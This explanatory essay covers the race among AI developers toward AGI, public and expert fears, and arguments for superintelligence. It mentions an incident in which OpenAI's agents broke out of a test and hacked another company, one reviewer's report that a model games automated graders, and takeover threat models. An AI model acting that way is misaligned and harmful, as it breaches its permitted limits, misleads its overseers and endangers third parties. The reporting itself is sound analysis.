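# The company race to artificial general intelligence and the fear that AI will surpass human intelligence

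## What are the companies racing to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Several companies say they are trying to build it. Some want to go further and build superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms the best people in nearly every intellectual field. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. As of December 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of Chinese firms. People call their competition a race because each developer seems to hurry partly because it believes its rivals will.

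### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of development is pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. With text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but isn't yet specialised for any task.

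The second stage, post-training, gives it one. Developers may train the model further on examples from a chosen field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The newest models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power each time someone uses them. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier improvements came largely from making models bigger, but a growing share now comes from post-training and this extra computation.

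All of this runs on compute, meaning processing power and the chips, software and infrastructure that supply it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few organisations try.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do what scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developers wanted. The problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend is called alignment. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model is very good at producing what an automated grader will score highly, which may differ from what the user asked for. This is one reviewer's impression, based on his own view and a collection of user reports.

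A model on its own only produces output when someone prompts it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays an extreme example from Anthropic. An engineer gave the company's Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This is Anthropic's own account of an experiment it chose to publicise, but it illustrates what the developers are aiming for better than a chatbot does.

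### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because a system must work with little direction and do better than people across most of the economy.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, instead divides AGI into levels. A system reaches the lowest general level, "emerging AGI", if it does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper already placed that year's ChatGPT at this level. The next level requires the performance of a median skilled adult.

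GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, easily reaches the lowest level of AGI, since a much earlier model already did, but it appears to fall short of the charter's definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Astra, on real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small office, so the result is little direct evidence about farming or law. But the charter's definition requires systems that beat people at most paid work, and these models could not yet match the staff of an organisation whose work happens mostly on a computer. Models also did poorly on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test in which agents search client records and prepare tax work. The best model passed 10.8% of its attempts at a strict threshold, and Astra's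 predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 4.8%.

A headline that AGI has arrived, or that it is decades away, means little unless the reader knows whose definition the writer is using. "Superintelligence" is starting to be used just as loosely. In the philosophical literature it means an intellect far above the human level in practically every domain. But Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's Superintelligence Labs took "personal superintelligence for everyone" as its goal, which sounds more like a product than a new kind of mind.

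### Who is racing, and how close together they are

The companies are releasing new models quickly. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, including 12 in the final six weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days. The evidence for xAI's latest model is thinner, as only a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, mentions a limited trial of Grok 4.8.

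| Developer | Recent leading models, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2; Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations (both 9 November) |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model (both 17 November) |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November); Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder 1.0; Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive tasks |
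| xAI (US) | Grok 4.7; Grok 4.8 on limited trial |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max (16 November) |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 Preview |

The top three models are very close. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines many tests into one index. Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind and Gemini 4 Neon four. Fable's lead depends on how much computing it spends on each answer, which users can choose. Mowshowitz notes that when Fable runs one notch below its maximum, it ties Astra at 62. Fable and Astra are also level on a second index, from Epoch.

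Different models lead on other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first on their benchmark of commercially valuable work but call it poor at software engineering. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's own comparison puts Gemini 4 Carbon slightly ahead of Fable on a test of business workflows.

The lead also changes hands quickly. In late October Google's Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that Google had announced it without letting anyone use it. Less than two weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and took first place. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Epoch's figures from early autumn, with GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. OpenAI had released Sol in July and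 Astra in September, so it gained four points in about two months, twice its lead over Anthropic, and at that pace a company that did not improve its models for a few months could expect to be overtaken.

Results are more uneven among the companies behind the leaders. On the tax test, Meta's Muse Wonder (6%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (5%) finished just ahead of GPT-6 Astra and well ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (3.2%). The two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Preview (1.6%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1.2%), scored lowest of those mentioned here. Their scores are not enough to establish a national gap, because this is one narrow test and Flash is DeepSeek's lighter line of models.

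Companies behind the leaders can also narrow the gap through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation makes a lead harder to keep, but it cannot push the frontier forward by itself because it needs a teacher.

Market shares also show a crowded field. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would produce, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. But the supply chain these developers depend on narrows to one or two firms. Advanced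 chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

Some technology giants have chosen not to compete for the lead. After its own AI plans slipped, Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini, according to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, now build their own models.

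### Why there are so many of them

Money and talent partly explain the number of competitors. Several founders have also said they entered the field because they did not trust whoever was ahead.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of these companies, in London in 2010. Hassabis has described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Elon Musk invested in DeepMind and told the broadcaster CNBC in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return. Google bought the company that year.

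The purchase alarmed people who feared what one company might do with such a technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, promising research free of any need to make a financial return. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left the board in early 2018.

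These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than a company's website because they were not written for the public, but they are not neutral. Altman was courting a rich backer who he knew was worried about Google.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic has since justified competing at the frontier with the argument Altman made in 2015, though he had a different rival in mind. The constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026 says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to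 others.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The same month, he registered his company xAI. He accused OpenAI of training its models to lie and said he wanted to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

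Not every company joined the race out of distrust. Meta and the Chinese firms had ordinary commercial reasons, and the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had ambitions as well as fears. Those founders reasoned that the race would happen anyway and that they could make its outcome safer by joining. But each new company became one more rival for the others to worry about. As early as 2018, OpenAI's charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

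The founders' argument rests on claims that need to be examined separately. The first question is whether AI can surpass people, as they assumed. The second is whether such AI would be dangerous and, if so, whether in anyone's hands or only in the wrong ones. The founders' own entry into the race raises the last question, which is whether competition between developers increases the danger.

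## Who is worried about the race, and what do they fear?

The founders of the AI companies distrusted one another, and most Americans now distrust the companies' leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in those leaders and only 3% had a lot. But people can distrust executives without fearing a race, and those who tell a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of jobs, hackers or the end of humanity.

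### What Americans tell pollsters

Survey questions about the speed of AI development are the most relevant to the race. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was ±2.9 percentage points.

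Earlier polls suggest that people who said in September that AI was advancing too quickly were not reacting to recent news. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and in mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. But 63% already held that view in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June. The share choosing "too quickly" was almost the same even though Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose.

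Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll. Polls conflict on age, so I would not draw conclusions about generations from them. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives 70% for people under 30 and 60% for those aged 60 and over. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, also describes young people as more concerned. In YouGov's poll, though, younger adults were more relaxed, with 28% of those under 45 saying the pace was about right, against 18% of older people.

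Several pollsters have also asked about human extinction, and their results look very inconsistent. Quinnipiac found the highest figure, with 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) both describe a poll that Politico commissioned from the research firm Public First. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of another poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

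| Poll (all 2026) | Sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published 21 October | Adults on Ipsos's panel | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |
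| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The inconsistency between the polls comes mostly from their questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can truthfully say they are concerned about it, so Quinnipiac's figure includes people who think extinction is improbable as well as people who expect it. Politico's much-quoted 63% combines three answers, the most popular of which is "moderate". Without that answer, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who chose "high risk" in ABC's poll. So roughly a third of Americans, perhaps a little fewer, consider extinction by AI a serious likelihood, and another third or so are uneasy about it.

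The party gap is again fairly small. In the Politico poll, about 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and about 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

When asked to choose, though, more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents doing it, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Campaigners therefore claim too much if they cite the 73% as evidence that the public fears a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their interests.

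### Slowing down, or stopping?

The share of Americans who want to stop the race depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers. Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, polled 2,000 adults, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose continued development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% chose to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

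Support for going slower in some form is much steadier. Quinnipiac's two answers add up to 77%. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted slow, heavily regulated development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters in which about 80% preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

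It is easy for respondents to favor caution in a poll, although the Fox question mentioned a drawback and they still chose caution by a wide margin. But CBS found that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China, so many people apparently want AI to slow down and their country to stay ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) reports from a June survey that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. People aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to think so.

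### Has the worry grown, and do other countries share it?

Pollsters rarely asked about extinction or the race before 2023, so the longer-running polls cover AI in general. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults. That share had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the summer of 2023, the first after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely moved since. In Gallup's polling (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

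Americans were about as gloomy about AI in general in the first half of 2026 as they had been three years earlier, when the models were far weaker. The summer's incidents hardly changed this. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and got nearly the same answers.

The 73% from 2026 isn't directly comparable with an older Quinnipiac result. In May 2023, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The 2023 question made people choose between threat and help, while the 2026 question only asked whether they were concerned. This difference in wording could account for the entire gap between the figures.

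Americans are also unusually worried by international standards. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, and in the median country 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Australia, but only 16% in South Korea. Support for regulation is much more widespread than such concern. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed some 48,000 people in 47 countries around the turn of 2025, and 70% thought AI needed regulation.

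China matters most here because American politicians so often cite it as the reason not to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Still, the difference is large. If public worry does slow developers down, it will probably not affect those in China and the United States equally.

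### What the polls cannot show

People who tell a pollster that they worry about extinction may not have thought about it before being asked. The Argument's poll provides a rare measure of the difference between this prompted concern and concern that people raise themselves. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% expected extinction and included it.

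Taken literally, the 27% figure means that some people expect the end of the species but care more about prices, which looks absurd. Some probably gave a quick answer to a strange question. Others may believe it and see nothing to be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver the Associated Press interviewed about its September poll, mentioned the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The Argument also polled people before the summer's incidents, and AI may have risen on their lists since. In a later survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI, though respondents were again asked about AI directly.

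One remedy is to ask open questions. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) describes how the consultancy did this with 1,087 adults in spring 2026 and recorded their spoken answers, so respondents had to name their worries themselves. This method costs more and produces messier answers, which may be why most pollsters still offer a list of worries to choose from.

Polls also group together largely unrelated fears. Theusch's main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), a March survey, found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The ABC poll separates the fears better than most because its respondents rated each risk separately. Among them, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% of greater economic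 inequality, and 33% of extinction.

CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so part of the concern about extinction may be a general dislike of the technology that people express in response to whatever question they are asked. However, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, is a form of hostility separate from fear of extinction. It also cautions that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will wipe anyone out, because most respondents have no special knowledge of the matter. Politicians can learn from the answers what voters will accept, but very little about the risk.

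### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics think the fear of extinction is itself harmful. After thousands of people signed the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. If attention is limited, headlines about the end of the world might leave less of it for people refused loans by biased algorithms.

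Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, dealt with present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks worried them. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups' answers would show the effect of the headlines.

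Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the critics were right, that concern should have fallen. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, which fits the ranking in the ABC poll.

I find this fairly strong evidence against the crowding-out claim when applied to ordinary readers, but weaker evidence when it's applied to legislators, journalists and funders. Parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, and reading a few headlines in a survey doesn't reproduce those limits. Years of such coverage might also affect people differently from one sitting.

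### The researchers and employees who are worried

Three of the people most often cited for their fears about AI are among the field's most distinguished researchers. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that the technology giants were in a competition that might be impossible to stop. At the end of 2024 he told the BBC that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer kinds of AI outside the commercial race. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All three signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

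In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates most of the systems that now cause alarm. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the worry was never confined to a few famous researchers. Hinton's own estimate is higher than the median, but many of his colleagues gave similar ones.

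Company employees have more recent knowledge than most academics because they see models before the public does. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked that staff who raise concerns be protected. In July 2026 employees published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of development. "Pacing" here means holding the growth of AI capability to a speed that safety work can match, without stopping it permanently. Executives had adopted the word by September, when Amodei made his appeal and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it.

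Other employees have resigned. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left the same spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take away the shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and, Landymore reports, accused it of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

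A resignation carries some weight because it is expensive. A chief executive who warns about a product may gain publicity, and 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, but an engineer who gives up shares has no such motive. But the people who leave are the most worried, and the public doesn't hear from the contented majority. Their reasons also vary. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter in which he described a world in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, so he evidently still wanted to work at the frontier despite having given up on one company's conduct.

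### Four complaints about the race

People who object to the race often raise several objections together, but these are about different problems, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

Bengio told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that competition between the leading laboratories pushes them to make AI more capable and to put too little into safety research. Leike, who had watched this happen from inside a laboratory, had the same complaint. Evidence of how firms behave could confirm or refute the claim. A developer that tested as thoroughly under competitive pressure as it would have without rivals would be a counterexample.

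Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in Washington in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into a technology that is transforming its world. Russell put the objection more harshly, telling the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth. Careful testing would not meet this objection, because companies would still need permission to risk other people's lives. But the strength of the objection depends on the size of the risk. Few people think it a scandal that nobody held a vote on the smartphone, and the lack of consent to AI would look much the same if the danger of extinction were one in a billion.

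Sanders also fears what the winner will do. In the same speech, he said that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI, and that they mainly wanted more wealth and power. OpenAI's founders had the same fear when they wrote to Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. This worry assumes that the winning company can control what it builds, while people who fear a runaway system assume that it can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it hardly matters who gets there first, because they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

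These two fears lead to different policies. Merging the whole effort into one careful project would remove the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give the project's managers the power that Sanders fears. Having many competing firms spreads that power but keeps the pressure to cut corners. Critics who hold both fears, as many do, need a remedy that involves someone other than the companies.

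Another complaint is that no company can stop alone. Russell told AFP that he believed the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm, and that some had told him so in private, but that none could do it unilaterally because their investors would replace them. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote that even if one laboratory truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up. On this view, even executives who were neither reckless nor greedy would behave in much the same way.

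Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it" when the Associated Press interviewed her about competition with China. She couldn't see why a rival's conduct should stop Americans from being more humane about it. Her moral objection is fair, but a company that acted on it might not make anyone safer, because its rivals might carry on.

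### Where specialists rank the race among other dangers

These complaints come from people who chose to speak up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic view, based on a survey of 272 experts from many countries who judged 24 AI risks for the five years from late 2025. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their ratings. Anonymity keeps junior people from deferring to famous ones, and repetition clears up disagreements that come only from misread definitions.

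One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated the severity of each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they do now. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, level at the top of the list with AI that has dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years.

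"Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, or damage of comparable scale to things like democracy, so a bad enough market crash would qualify. The experts' 16.6% is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk and can't be compared with Hinton's 10% to 20%. It is an average of opinions, with an uncertainty interval of 12.0% to 21.6%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and aren't calibrated frequencies.

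The race ranked much lower on another question in the same study. When all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then the centralisation of power with 23.5%, followed by disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Part of the explanation is that only experts with knowledge of a given risk rated its severity, while everyone chose their top three. Another part may be that racing is more a cause than a harm, so an expert who thinks it leads to an AI-assisted cyberattack can reasonably list the cyberattack instead.

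The experts also estimated the risks if organisations and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. With those efforts, they put the chance of catastrophe from competition at 7%, down from 16.6%. The chance fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 21.0% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks have more room to fall. But competition started lower than the other two risks and still fell by more than half, while they fell by less than half, so room to fall can't fully explain the difference. The experts seem to think the risk from racing is comparatively easy to reduce.

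The 7% is an estimate of the danger if these efforts take place, with much of the problem already solved. Under competition, most of the difficulty is getting developers to make these efforts, because a developer that invests in caution bears the burden while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit.

The study also gives some support to the complaint about consent. Experts rated users and other members of the public as most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave them little responsibility for addressing those risks and assigned most of it to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers and people who take medicines also depend on other people's care. In those fields, binding standards and legal liability make the responsible parties take that care. They find that such arrangements for AI are either very new or absent.

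### The case that the fear is misplaced

Many informed people think the fears are overblown. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". President Trump, for different reasons, has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute these fears in *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote at Princeton in 2025. They regard AI as a technology like electricity, which changes the world over decades as people slowly adapt their work to it. They accept that competition can lead firms to neglect safety, but they think the danger lies mainly in how firms in each industry deploy AI, and that the industry's regulators can deal with it.

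Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example against the argument that companies win races by cutting corners. Several companies raced to put them on the road. Uber gave up its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its permits after a serious accident in 2023 and later lost its funding. Waymo, which had moved more cautiously, came out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that competition did little to discourage the harms of social media, because those harms were diffuse and hard to trace to one company.

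That contrast seems right to me. Competition can reward the careful firm after a car crash because the crash is visible, has an obvious culprit and leaves the rest of the world intact to learn from it. An AI accident might share those features, but it might instead resemble social media or be too large for anyone to learn from afterwards. The July attack also counts against the view that the danger lies in deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so the harm did not depend on a customer using them.

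## What does the argument that AI could surpass human intelligence claim?

People who argue about whether AI will surpass human intelligence often have different claims in mind. Some mean only that such AI is possible. Others mean that someone will build it, that someone will build it soon, or that it will arrive suddenly, with AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or even days. These claims depend on different premises, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

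| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI can surpass people | People can build a machine that does what the brain does, and human ability is not the upper limit |
| AI will surpass people | The same, and developers keep going without a disaster or a ban stopping them |
| It will happen soon | The same, and developers can clear the remaining obstacles within years or a few decades |
| It will happen suddenly | AI can improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down |

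The claims that AI will surpass human intelligence soon and that it will do so suddenly are the easiest to confuse. AI might gradually surpass people by 2035 through steady engineering, without an intelligence explosion. It might also stay below the human level until 2200 and then far exceed it within a few months.

### Good's machine that designs machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could surpass human intelligence suddenly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion"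 that left human intelligence far behind.

The argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone, so it doesn't establish that anyone will manage to build the first one. It also leaves out how much such a machine could improve on its own design, and how quickly. The machine might improve by half or by a thousandth, in a week or in a decade, and only some of those combinations would count as an "explosion". The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

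Good expected that designers would first need to understand the human brain, or human thought, much better. The developers of current models relied on training instead, but his argument doesn't depend on how the first machine is made.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not mean the argument as a warning. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control, according to the fuller quotation on the reading site Bookmate. Later writers often drop this condition when they quote him.

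### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument in steps, so that a critic has to name the step to reject. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" in his usage is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

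1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could prevent it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

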